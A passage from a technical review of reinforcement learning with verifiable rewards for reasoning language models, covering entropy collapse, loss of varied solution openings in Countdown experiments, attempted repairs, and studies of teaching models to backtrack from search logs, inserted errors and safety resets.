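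The pressure against B weakens as B becomes rare, so the formula alone does not describe a runaway process. The narrowing reinforces itself by limiting what the model tries. According to *What Broke & Why*, a model with less varied choices finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours, which lowers entropy again. The model also gets less practice at finishing solutions that start with B, so B may never improve enough to overtake A.

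### Does accuracy cost entropy?

An influential finding is that models seem to gain reward by losing entropy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven open models and three training algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance. Performance R and entropy H fitted the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b are positive constants estimated from the data. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) interprets a as the rate at which training converts entropy into performance, and b − a as the maximum performance, reached when entropy is zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, for example, performance would be 0.36 at an entropy of 1 and at most 0.70.

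But the curve describes training without intervention to keep entropy up. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers adjusted the training to keep entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than without the adjustment. Other researchers have improved models by deliberately lowering entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites these conflicting results and asks whether entropy directly affects performance.

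One reason for the conflict may be that average entropy doesn't show where the uncertainty is. Most tokens in a solution follow almost automatically from the text before them, and only a few involve a real choice of route. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with reinforcement learning on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. They did as well as models trained on every token, and sometimes better.

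These decision tokens can occur anywhere in a trace. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) finds that late in training, learning depends strongly on high-entropy tokens near the end of solutions. Entropy alone therefore doesn't show that the opening matters most. To test whether it does, researchers need a task in which they can list the alternatives the model has stopped using.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

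Countdown is such a task, because a program can find every valid solution. Zhou and Li group the solutions by their first number and operation. For 4, 5, 7 and 9 with the target 24, the possible openings include 4 ×, 5 −, 7 × and 9 −. The chance of solving a problem through opening b is then

P(choose b) × P(finish correctly, given b).

They call the two factors access and execution. They identify the opening from the final answer, so a trace that tries 9 − 7, backtracks, and answers 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 counts as opening with 4 ×.

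They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the reward a second model predicted. At several points in training, they sampled 320 solutions to each of 150 new problems and measured solution coverage, the share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared among the samples.

| Training updates | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
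|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |

Coverage rose at first, largely because the untrained model seldom gave its answer in the required format. From update 50 to update 275, coverage fell by two-thirds, from 0.337 to 0.111, while pass@1 rose about 5.6-fold, from 0.051 to 0.285. Zhou and Li write that pass@1 increased more than fiftyfold between these two updates, but their figures show an increase that large only when measured from update 25.

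The model lost coverage on problems it could still solve, as well as on hard problems it stopped solving. On the 58 problems it solved at both update 50 and update 275, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. It solved another 33 problems at update 50 but none of them at update 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Those 33 are harder to interpret because the late model gave no readable answer to any of them in the main test. Over all 150 problems, only 29 percent of its attempts contained a readable answer, and 98 percent of those answers were correct. The test also stopped each attempt at 256 tokens, a quarter of the training limit. Some of the late model's failures may therefore be unfinished searches rather than commitments to wrong answers.

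To find where in a solution the probabilities had changed, Zhou and Li used their program to write 1,530 valid solutions and measured the model's next-token loss on them at updates 25 and 275. Between these updates, the loss rose by 4.50 nats (natural-log units) per token before the first operation and by 0.28 nats per token after it. The typical token before the first operation thus became about 90 times less probable, and the typical later token about 1.3 times less probable.

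The contrast is smaller when surprise is summed over tokens, because an opening has only about two of them. Total surprise rose by 8.50 nats for the opening and 3.06 for the rest. The measure also captures more than the choice of opening. The largest rise came at the first number, where surprise was already 8.6 nats at update 25. An even choice among four numbers would give only 1.4 nats, so the model apparently assigned very little probability to any number at that point.

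Supplying an opening gives better evidence. The researchers restated the problem, added a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *", and counted how often the model reached a valid solution through that opening. At update 275, the rate was 0.018 without the opening and 0.212 with it. Continuing the arithmetic at random would have succeeded at a rate of 0.070. At update 50, the model's rate with the same openings was only 0.113, so training had made it better at finishing solutions that it had become less likely to start.

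The model could still complete solutions from openings it had apparently abandoned. It had used 28 openings at least 5 percent of the time at update 50 but never in 320 attempts at update 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the late model succeeded 52.9 percent of the time. It succeeded only 8.7 percent of the time with a broader set of 276 openings that it never chose, so not every unused opening leads to a working solution.

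The improvement from 0.018 to 0.212 also starts from an unusually low baseline, evidently because the unfamiliar wording of the restated problem disrupted the late model. Given that wording and no opening, the model reached a valid solution by any route only 6 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent in ordinary use.

Zhou and Li avoid this difficulty with a second training run, in which someone else had trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. They tested it using the prompt from its training. Between updates 25 and 450, its coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while its pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429. Supplying an opening to the late model raised its success rate through that opening from 0.104 to 0.188, but lowered its success rate by any route from 0.434 to 0.354. A single attempt was more likely to succeed with the model's preferred openings than with the supplied ones,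 and the reward measures only single attempts.

Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so the researchers measured the entropy of the first calculation in the trace instead. Across six benchmarks, this entropy fell by 30 percent after RLVR in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 41 percent in a 14-billion-parameter one. Pass@1 rose in both models, and pass@64 barely changed.

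One primary-school problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given that he now has 110. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR, it never worked backwards in 64 attempts, 53 of which began with the same equation. The model could still solve the problem, so the loss of variety did no harm there.

### Which repairs work?

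If the model has mainly lost access to ways of starting a solution, repairs should work best when they change how it starts. Zhou and Li compared several repairs on 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Change to the model at update 275 | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Force a different first operation | 0.286 | 0.104 |
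| Sample more randomly | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in the early model's probabilities in the final answer | 0.269 | 0.105 |
| Mix in the early model's probabilities during the reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average some late layers with the early model's | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Take half of the attempts from the early model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

The early model is the same model at update 50. Among the methods that didn't reduce accuracy, averaging nine of the late layers with the early model's weights restored the most coverage, but this was less than a fifth of what had been lost since update 50. Taking half of the attempts from the early model restored more coverage but reduced accuracy considerably. Zhou and Li treat requesting a different method as a failure and mixing probabilities during the reasoning as a success, but the two gains are almost identical, and mixing was only more consistent across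 problems.

The clearest support for their explanation comes from another test that divided the attempts among all the openings that could work. With the same total number of tokens, this raised coverage by 0.077 at update 275 but made no difference at update 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own. The method needs a program that can already identify which openings can work, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

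### Models that keep varied openings

Some models become more accurate in RLVR with little loss of variety. Zhou and Li measured the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model after each stage of its training. From supervised fine-tuning to the end of RLVR, pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613 and pass@64 from 0.781 to 0.828, while first-calculation entropy fell only from 1.189 to 1.137. In a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on two benchmarks, while this entropy rose slightly on one and fell slightly on the other. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which had no RLVR stage of its own, had a first-calculation entropy of 1.240.

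OLMo-3 may have had less diversity left to lose when RLVR began. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reasoning version of the model lost 62 percent of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and that RLVR then restored a little. A version trained by RLVR directly from the pretrained model kept 93 percent. These results seem to conflict with the idea that RLVR is what narrows a model. But the study compared only the meaning of final answers on 15 tasks, not the reasoning traces, and traces that open quite differently can reach the same answer.

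The ability to revise may also preserve variety. Suppose the model in the run with openings A and B learns to recover from half of its failures within the same trace. A's success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent and B's from 40 to 70. The difference between them halves, and so does the pressure to drop B. This could explain why openings stayed varied in distilled models and OLMo-3, which learned from long traces full of revisions, but the comparisons above do not test it.

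Supervised fine-tuning on several solutions per problem also keeps coverage high. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model that the GRPO run started from, using solutions their program had found.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 450 updates | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |
| SFT, 1 solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.856 | 0.471 |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
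| SFT, 4 solutions | 0.333 | 0.916 | 0.709 |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 0.293 | 0.903 | 0.766 |

Every fine-tuned model had higher coverage than the GRPO model but lower pass@1. A fairer comparison would use a GRPO model with the same pass@1 as the fine-tuned models. On a separate set of problems, with 64 attempts at each, the GRPO model's pass@1 rose from 0.142 to 0.321 in the first 100 updates, while its coverage rose from 0.358 to 0.385. Coverage fell only later, so stopping early might have avoided much of the drop.

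A model fine-tuned on varied examples may not keep giving varied responses. After another 500 updates of GRPO, the entropy of responses from the model fine-tuned on four solutions fell to 0.085 nats, though the researchers did not report its coverage afterwards. RLVR can therefore narrow a model's choices whether or not it started with many. Unexplained forks in worked solutions can also narrow them, by making a fine-tuned model overconfident.

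### Training on openings and rare words

Sun and colleagues found that the first 15 percent of a trace strongly affects the outcome, then designed a training method that updates only that part.

1. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and the method keeps the first 15 percent of each.
2. From each of these prefixes, the model writes eight continuations.
3. The reward for a prefix is the number of correct answers among the eight continuations and the original attempt, so it runs from 0 to 9.
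4. Training changes the probabilities of the prefix tokens only. Whenever accuracy stops improving, the method lengthens the prefix by another 5 percent of the trace, up to 35 percent.

Averaging over several continuations makes an opening's reward less noisy. If an opening leads to a correct answer half the time, a single continuation would give it a reward of 0 or 1 by chance. Averaging nine continuations cuts the standard deviation of the reward from 0.50 to 0.17.

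Across five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 69.3 percent with this method, compared with 60.4 percent with GRPO and 64.4 percent with DAPO, a variant of GRPO designed in part to prevent entropy collapse. But with only one continuation per prefix, the method reached 60.5 percent, about the same as GRPO. Restricting training to openings was therefore not enough, and the gain seems to come from judging them more accurately. Sun and colleagues report neither pass@k nor the variety of openings. Their method teaches the model to start well, but it might also speed up the narrowing, because a more accurate reward singles out the best opening sooner.

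Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, try to preserve alternatives directly by focusing on words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can introduce a new line of reasoning. These words often have low probability, and when they occur in failed attempts, training makes them rarer still. A general entropy bonus doesn't solve this, because it also makes irrelevant words such as "cost" more likely, and in their experiments it made training collapse sooner.

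Their method protects a token only if it is among the least probable 1 percent of those sampled, belongs to an attempt with a negative advantage, and has at least 2 percent of the probability of the most likely token at that position. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the threshold is 0.012, so a "wait" at 0.02 can be protected but a "cost" at 0.001 cannot. The method protects a token by adding a penalty that grows as the token's probability approaches zero.

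A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 60.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for GRPO and 50.4 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. Protecting the tokens at high-entropy positions instead did not help. Huang and colleagues found that many of those tokens were formatting marks or routine terms such as "sqrt", which casts some doubt on the idea that high entropy marks a choice of route. *PAEC* (Position-Aware Entropy Calibration, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps entropy from falling too low only at positions where the decision seems to matter.

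### Narrow openings and lock-in

How much a model's openings vary across attempts does not determine whether it gets locked into the one it picks. Measures of variety compare separate attempts, so they don't measure what the model does after a bad start.

Zhou and Li's GRPO run suggests that reinforcement learning may narrow the first step of a trace more than the opening of the final answer. The entropy of the first step fell from 2.225 to 0.081 nats. If there were only two options, that would mean choosing the same one about 98 percent of the time. The entropy of the openings in the model's correct final answers was still 0.760. Late in training, the model seems to have begun almost every trace on a given problem the same way and then often moved on to something else, though the two measures define an opening differently.

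The best direct evidence comes from Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 maze solutions from a program that always had the correct route, then trained them with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. RLVR made the models' routes less varied. But it also raised the average probability that they would step back when the researchers placed them in dead ends, from 0.7 to 15.4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.5 to 16.9 percent in the 3-billion-parameter one.

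So the same training reduced variety across attempts but improved revision within them. Even so, the larger model still had no chance of stepping back in 1,824 of about 2,500 dead ends. Its very low initial rate of stepping back would be expected from exposure bias if the program's solutions never entered a dead end.

The narrower range of routes hurt the model when the software blocked all moves into walls. With the blocking, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 62.6 percent of mazes before RLVR and 39.2 percent after it. Without the blocking, RLVR raised its success rate from 7.6 to 13.0 percent.

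Saha and colleagues found a similar combination in mathematics. They sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and grouped them by meaning. RLVR reduced the number of distinct continuations by about 2 in one distilled model and 8 in another. When they inserted a step from an unrelated problem into partial solutions, the models trained with RLVR reached the right answer more often than the distilled ones. However, a step from another problem is easier to dismiss than a plausible bad start. The RLVR models may also have done better because they were better at mathematics.

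Other results suggest that narrowing can contribute to lock-in. Zhou and Li placed a failed attempt in the trace and prompted the model to try again. Its rate of solving the problem through a particular alternative opening fell from 0.031 at update 50 to 0.015 at update 275. When they also supplied the first calculation, the rate rose from 0.147 to 0.211 between the same updates. Training had made the model less likely to try the alternative after a failure but better at carrying it out.

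They then took the late model's failed traces on the 33 problems it had stopped solving. When they added nothing at the point of retrying, 11.7 percent of continuations reached a valid solution. Adding a workable opening raised this to 22.7 percent, and adding an unworkable one lowered it to 6.9 percent. This agrees with the earlier finding that "wait" helps a model much less than notes from another attempt. But 11.7 percent is surprisingly high for problems on which 2,048 ordinary attempts had all failed, so the test itself must have removed some other obstacle.

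Confidence in the middle of a trace may also keep a model on a failing path. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed solutions by two pretrained Qwen3 models just before 32-token passages with low or high entropy. The larger model reached the right answer in 3.2 percent of restarts before a low-entropy passage and 15.9 percent before a high-entropy one. It also tended to write much the same text again when restarted before a low-entropy passage.

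If RLVR lowers entropy at such points, it could make a model repeat its mistakes more consistently. But these models had not been through RLVR, and a passage may have low entropy because the error came earlier and the model is only stating its result. Yeo and colleagues also changed the training so that failed attempts lose the most probability where the model was confident. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.2 percent, compared with 12.5 percent under GRPO, and its pass@32 was 53.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent. The method also strengthens uncertain choices in successful attempts, so the gain may not come from making repeated failures less likely.

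RLVR might also weaken revision by making words like "wait" routine. After ordinary GRPO, Huang and colleagues found that these words appeared mostly where the model was already almost certain to write them. Such a "wait" may be part of a fixed pattern and no longer a response to doubt. Huang and colleagues did not check whether the text after "wait" changed the answer, and OLMo-3 is a counterexample because it wrote "wait" after planted errors more often after RLVR than before.

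To settle this, researchers would have to insert the same bad openings into a model's traces before and after RLVR, and check whether the model gets worse at recovering as its own openings become less varied. The maze experiment is the closest to this test, and the model's recovery improved in it.

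## Can a model learn to backtrack from written examples?

Models can learn to backtrack from written examples, but the clearest successes are on artificial problems, with models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model on such examples readily teaches it to announce a mistake, but is much less effective at teaching it to notice its own mistakes or replace them with something better. Even when accuracy improves, the reason is hard to determine, because the examples both give the model practice in fixing errors and make it more likely to reverse course at all.

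### What a training example contains

Take the Countdown numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 again, with the target 24. A training example could read:

> 4 × 7 = 28, leaving 5, 9 and 28. 28 + 9 = 37, leaving 5 and 37. BACK. 28 + 5 = 33, leaving 9 and 33. 33 − 9 = 24.

The step to 37 is legal, but 5 and 37 cannot make 24. The token BACK marks that step as wrong. The next step uses 5, 9 and 28, the numbers available before the wrong step, so the example also shows how far to return. The rest of the example is an ordinary solution.

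The signal can be a special token, as here, or ordinary words such as "wait, that's wrong". Software can act on a special token, for instance by deleting the rejected step, but the token doesn't appear in the model's pretraining data. The word "wait" does, though many of its uses there have nothing to do with an error.

Researchers also need a source of errors. A program can insert them into correct solutions, which takes little effort and gives their exact locations. Search algorithm logs contain many dead ends. The model's own failed attempts contain the errors it most needs to repair, but then something has to find them, as the teacher model does in MOTAB.

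Finally, researchers must decide whether to train the model to predict the wrong step. Many of them mask it, which means that the step stays in the prefix but contributes nothing to the loss:

L = −[log P(sound step | question) + log P(BACK | question, sound step, wrong step) + log P(correction | everything before it)].

The model then learns what to do after 28 + 9 = 37 without learning to write that step. If half of the examples went wrong at this point and the loss covered every token, the model would learn to go wrong there half the time.

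### Learning from search logs

Published solutions seldom show any of this. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants found it. Many tried standard constructions that don't work. The solution is easy to find online, but there is little discussion of why those constructions fail.

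In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran 12 versions of two standard search algorithms on 500,000 Countdown problems and wrote out each search as text, including the dead ends and backtracking. They trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these logs and another on the shortest correct solutions to the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on logs solved 51.27 percent, while the model trained on solutions solved 25.73 percent.

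This happened even though only 57 percent of the logs reached a solution. The model trained on logs had about 285,000 correct solutions in its training data, compared with 500,000 for the other model. The positions that the log-trained model visited did not closely match those of any single search method, so it was not simply copying one algorithm.

But the comparison favours the model that searches. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the trace, and a trace could include many attempts, while the other model had only one. If that other model solved each problem with probability 0.2573 and its attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.7427³ = 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the search logs may still have taught something that repeated sampling would not provide. *To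 Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares backtracking with repeated sampling and finds that backtracking does better on some tasks and worse on others, partly because detailed logs can limit a model to the search strategy they demonstrate.

Logs also get long. With five starting numbers instead of four, a Countdown search can take 60,000 tokens, while this model's context window was 4,096 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that Stream of Search keeps its logs short by guiding the search with rules of thumb, though the search then solves somewhat fewer problems. More recent work, such as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026), applies the idea to existing language models by writing the steps of a search for a logical proof in ordinary sentences.

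### Errors with immediate corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used much shorter detours. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. If crates depend on boxes, for example, a typical mistake is to start computing the crates first. The training text then reads "Define crates as BACK. Define boxes as …", which corrects the mistake before it leads to a wrong calculation.

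At the start of each sentence in a solution, a program inserted such an error with a fixed probability, called the retry rate. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the table gives their accuracy on problems with 23. The retry rate was 0.2 wherever the text contained errors.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on error-free solutions | 77.7% |
| Pretraining on solutions with corrected errors | 91.6% |
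| Error-free pretraining, then light fine-tuning on corrected errors | 63.3–79.3% |
| Error-free pretraining, then full fine-tuning on corrected errors | 88.3% |

Pretraining on errors in this way raised accuracy substantially, and a retry rate of 0.5 raised it further, to 93.6 percent. The models trained on the same number of tokens whether or not their text contained errors, so those given text with errors trained on fewer problems.

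Masking the errors made little difference in pretraining. With a retry rate of 0.5, accuracy was 94.8 percent with the mask and 93.6 percent without it. Ye and colleagues explain why. If a step has two right options and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples go wrong there, the model gives each right option a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one 0.0625. Software that picks the most probable option will still pick a right one. It is more likely to pick a wrong one if it samples at random, as it usually does for reasoning models.

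Light fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, never improved much on the original model. The smallest version lowered accuracy to 74.3 percent with the errors masked and 63.3 percent without masking. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as much text as the pretraining had.

Detecting errors was much easier than correcting them. The internal state of a model that had only seen correct solutions showed with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Using this signal to reject bad steps and sample new ones raised the model's accuracy only from about 78 to 80 percent. One reason is that the 99 percent covers all quantities, and when the model had made a mistake, its internal state revealed the problem only about 60 percent of the time.

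The pretrained models seldom repaired their mistakes. With a retry rate of 0.2 in training, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Those returns could explain the 14-point gain only if nearly half of them rescued a solution that would otherwise have failed. The examples also show which quantities are not ready, and this may have helped the model choose correctly in the first place.

A version of the data that is easier to produce supports the same conclusion. The program inserted the name of any quantity from later in the solution, without checking whether it was an error at that point. Such examples mostly teach a model not to skip ahead. With a retry rate of 0.1, they raised accuracy to 90.1 percent, but at a rate of 0.5 they did harm, lowering it to 61.1 percent.

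### Taking back an unsafe answer

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, applies backtracking to harmful answers. When the model has begun one, it can write a special RESET token and start over. The software hides the abandoned text from the user, but that text stays in the model's context.

Each fine-tuning example consists of a harmful request, the beginning of an unsafe answer, the RESET token and a safe answer. The loss covers only the RESET token and the safe answer. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In some pairs, the better response resets after an unsafe beginning. In others, the worse response resets after a safe beginning and gives an unsafe answer, which teaches the model not to reset needlessly.

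| Training | Unsafe answers, Gemma-2-2B | Unsafe answers, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, no backtracking | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuning only, with backtracking | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning and preference pairs, no backtracking | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning and preference pairs, with backtracking | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Written examples alone barely helped, because the models rarely backtracked after training on them. After fine-tuning, Llama reset in 0.2 percent of its answers to the test prompts, although about 5 percent of its answers were unsafe. After training on the preference pairs, it reset in 49.9 percent, far more often than it can have needed to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these unnecessary resets, which delayed the visible answer by about a second on average.

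Backtracking is also easier in safety than in mathematics, because a model that doubts its answer can nearly always refuse, and the refusal will count as safe. In mathematics, it has to find an answer that works. Resetting also discards the whole response so far, whereas a reasoning model should keep the sound part of its trace. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) comes closer to this by training a model to produce a token that specifies how far to go back. The training examples are safe answers into which a program has inserted a violation.

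### Self-Backtracking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, proposed Self-Backtracking, in which the model learns to flag a bad step and a search program returns to an earlier one. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 500,000 Countdown examples, half of them optimal solutions and half backtracking examples.

Each backtracking example contains the beginning of an optimal solution, one wrong step and a backtrack token, with no correction afterward. One fifth of the wrong steps are legal but leave the correct path, two fifths contain false arithmetic, and two fifths use a number the player does not have. The legal but wrong steps come from a depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before trying another.

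The loss adds a part for each half of the data, L = L_SFT + L_backtrack. For a question x with optimal solution y,

L_SFT = −average of log p(y | x),

L_backtrack = −average of [log p(beginning of y | x) + log p(backtrack token | x, beginning of y, wrong step)].

The wrong step appears only in the model's input, and the loss is masked so that training doesn't teach the model to produce that step. The program then runs a search to answer a new question.

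1. It samples N continuations from the model and keeps those without a backtrack token as candidate answers.
2. From those with the token, it takes √N, removes the last step of each, and samples again from what remains.
3. It repeats this up to b times.
4. It returns the candidate to which the model gives the highest average probability per token.

With N = 16, for example, the program goes back from at most four rejected attempts in each round. With b = 0, it never goes back, and it uses the token only to discard attempts. The results below are for 5,000 new problems whose targets had appeared in training.

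| Method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on optimal solutions, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Trained with backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| The same model, search with N = 32, b = 0 | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| The same model, search with N = 32, b = 1 | 73.5% | 64.1% |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of more than 40 percent over training on optimal solutions, and the smaller model's gain was 45 points. But the gains appear only once the search begins. When the models wrote out their most probable answer instead, training on backtracking examples did not help the smaller model and made the larger one worse.

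Backtracking also accounts for little of the gain. Most of it comes from sampling 32 attempts, discarding those the model rejects and choosing the most probable of the rest. One round of backtracking adds another 3 or 4 points. The results don't show what the backtrack token contributes, because that would require sampling 32 answers from the model trained only on optimal solutions and choosing among them by probability. The closest comparison is a method that uses a separately trained scoring model to choose among several answers. It reached 41 percent with eight answers but fell to 26 percent with 32, apparently because with more answers the scoring model was more likely to rate a bad one highest.

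Allowing more rounds hardly helped, because the second set of alternatives was much less varied than the first. A model may therefore treat a step as wrong and still generate few different alternatives.

Self-Backtracking provides little evidence about path lock-in, because the program removes the rejected step before the model continues. The model therefore never has to recover with the error still in its context, or overcome any pressure the error might create to stay consistent with it. The method is closer to the restarts that Chen and colleagues performed by cutting failed traces than to a model correcting itself as it writes.

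### Inserted errors and real ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each masked and followed in the same trace by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step.

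The method improved accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two of the three models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing. The researchers had added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one. If difficult checks had been the obstacle, the method should have worked well on Sudoku.

To test what the models had learned, the researchers cut solutions off right after an error and let the models continue. The program that had produced the training data inserted some of the errors. Others were real mistakes by a copy of the same model fine-tuned only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model flagged 94 percent of the inserted errors but only 8 percent of the real ones. On multiplication, it flagged 78 percent of the real errors but corrected only 40 percent.

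The program that inserted errors could produce realistic ones. For 95 to 99 percent of the real multiplication errors, it produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. The models had trained on about 100,000 wrong steps, so they had probably seen most kinds of error they would later make, but they had not seen those errors in the places where they would make them.

A likely explanation is that the models learned to flag surprising steps as errors. Suppose a model is adding 9,872 and 86,380 and would give the correct answer, 96,252. If the text instead contains 106,252, to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the surprisal is 4.6 nats, which the model can use as a sign of error. But if the model wrongly gives 106,252 a probability of 0.6, the surprisal is only 0.5 nats, and that sign is missing. Inserted errors mostly replace steps the model would have gotten right,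 so they have high surprisal, unlike the errors the model makes itself.

This would also explain why the Qwen model wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong step. If that step is still the model's best guess, writing that it was a mistake doesn't produce a better one. Wu and colleagues say that models repeated the wrong step almost every time they announced an error without fixing it, but their figures for Qwen on multiplication imply a lower rate, at most about two in five.

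Real errors tend to occur at difficult steps, while inserted ones occur anywhere, so some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of the step rather than the source of the error. Inserting errors only at steps the model usually gets wrong would help settle this.

### Learning the words without the skill

A similar gap between announcing a correction and making one appears in a larger model writing ordinary prose. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that begin off topic, then contain a phrase acknowledging the mistake, such as "Wait, that's not right", followed by a proper answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the corrections, masking the off-topic beginnings. They tested the model by altering its internal activity as it wrote to push it towards an unrelated subject.

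The model tried to correct itself more often when its training data contained more self-correction, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed flat. The training would therefore look successful under the usual measure, which counts how often a model says "wait". However, the researchers kept pushing the model off topic while it was correcting itself, which may have limited how good the corrections could be. They also tried only one training recipe.

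In a further experiment from the same work, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic beginning of an answer and let it continue without that interference. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the answer. So a bad prefix can itself prompt a reversal, even in a model without special training in reasoning, though it usually did not. Drifting from probability to body positions is also easier to notice than a poor choice of method.

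If the problem with inserted errors is that they fall in the wrong places, training on errors that models actually make should work better. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) does this for logic problems written in ordinary language. A model writes one step at a time, a second program translates each step into formal logic, and an automatic solver checks whether it follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again. Each training example contains the sound steps, a rejected step, a backtrack token and the verified continuation. The loss covers the whole text, including the rejected step.

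About 6,000 such examples were enough to improve three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over eight test sets, the fine-tuned Llama model answered 68.1 percent of questions correctly without the solver, compared with 56.8 percent for the original model with it. The corresponding figures were 63.1 and 52.8 percent for Mistral, and 71.2 and 70.6 percent for Qwen.

These are the most encouraging results from fine-tuning, but they do not show that backtracking produced the gain in accuracy, because the models also learned from thousands of verified solutions to problems like those in the tests. Hu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on data without the backtracking, and more of its steps failed the solver's check. But they report that comparison only for measures based on step validity, and only for Qwen, the model whose accuracy had improved least.

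The distilled Qwen models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's retractions in open-ended mathematics, may have a similar weakness. They write "wait" often enough, so if they don't recover from a bad opening, it is more likely because they can't reliably tell when to write it or have no better idea to try next.

### Missing practice or consistency pressure?

If a model recovers better after training on examples like the one with BACK, exposure bias and consistency pressure could both explain the improvement. Each example teaches the model how to get out of a bad position and also that corrections often follow errors, so a rise in accuracy alone can't show which lesson helped.

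A little fine-tuning was not enough to make models turn back in the word problems of Ye and colleagues, which suggests that the models lacked a skill. If they had failed only because reversals are rare in text, the fine-tuning should have been enough to change their expectations. But those models had read no reversals before fine-tuning, unlike a model pretrained on the web. Wu and colleagues' models had learned very well that a correction follows an inserted error, but this expectation mostly failed to carry over to real errors. A model that does not recognise an error can hardly treat it as a cue for correction.

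An experiment could separate the two accounts by teaching each lesson to a separate copy of a model. The first copy would train on error-free Countdown solutions and on texts about other subjects in which authors correct themselves, such as a historian fixing a wrong date in the next line. It would learn that reversals are normal without practising any in Countdown. The second would train on Countdown questions that include a failed opening from the model's own attempts, attributed to another player. Each question would be followed by a solution that takes a different approach. This copy would practise finding alternatives to its own bad starts but would never see an author reverse course. As a control, a third copy would train on the same amount of ordinary Countdown text.

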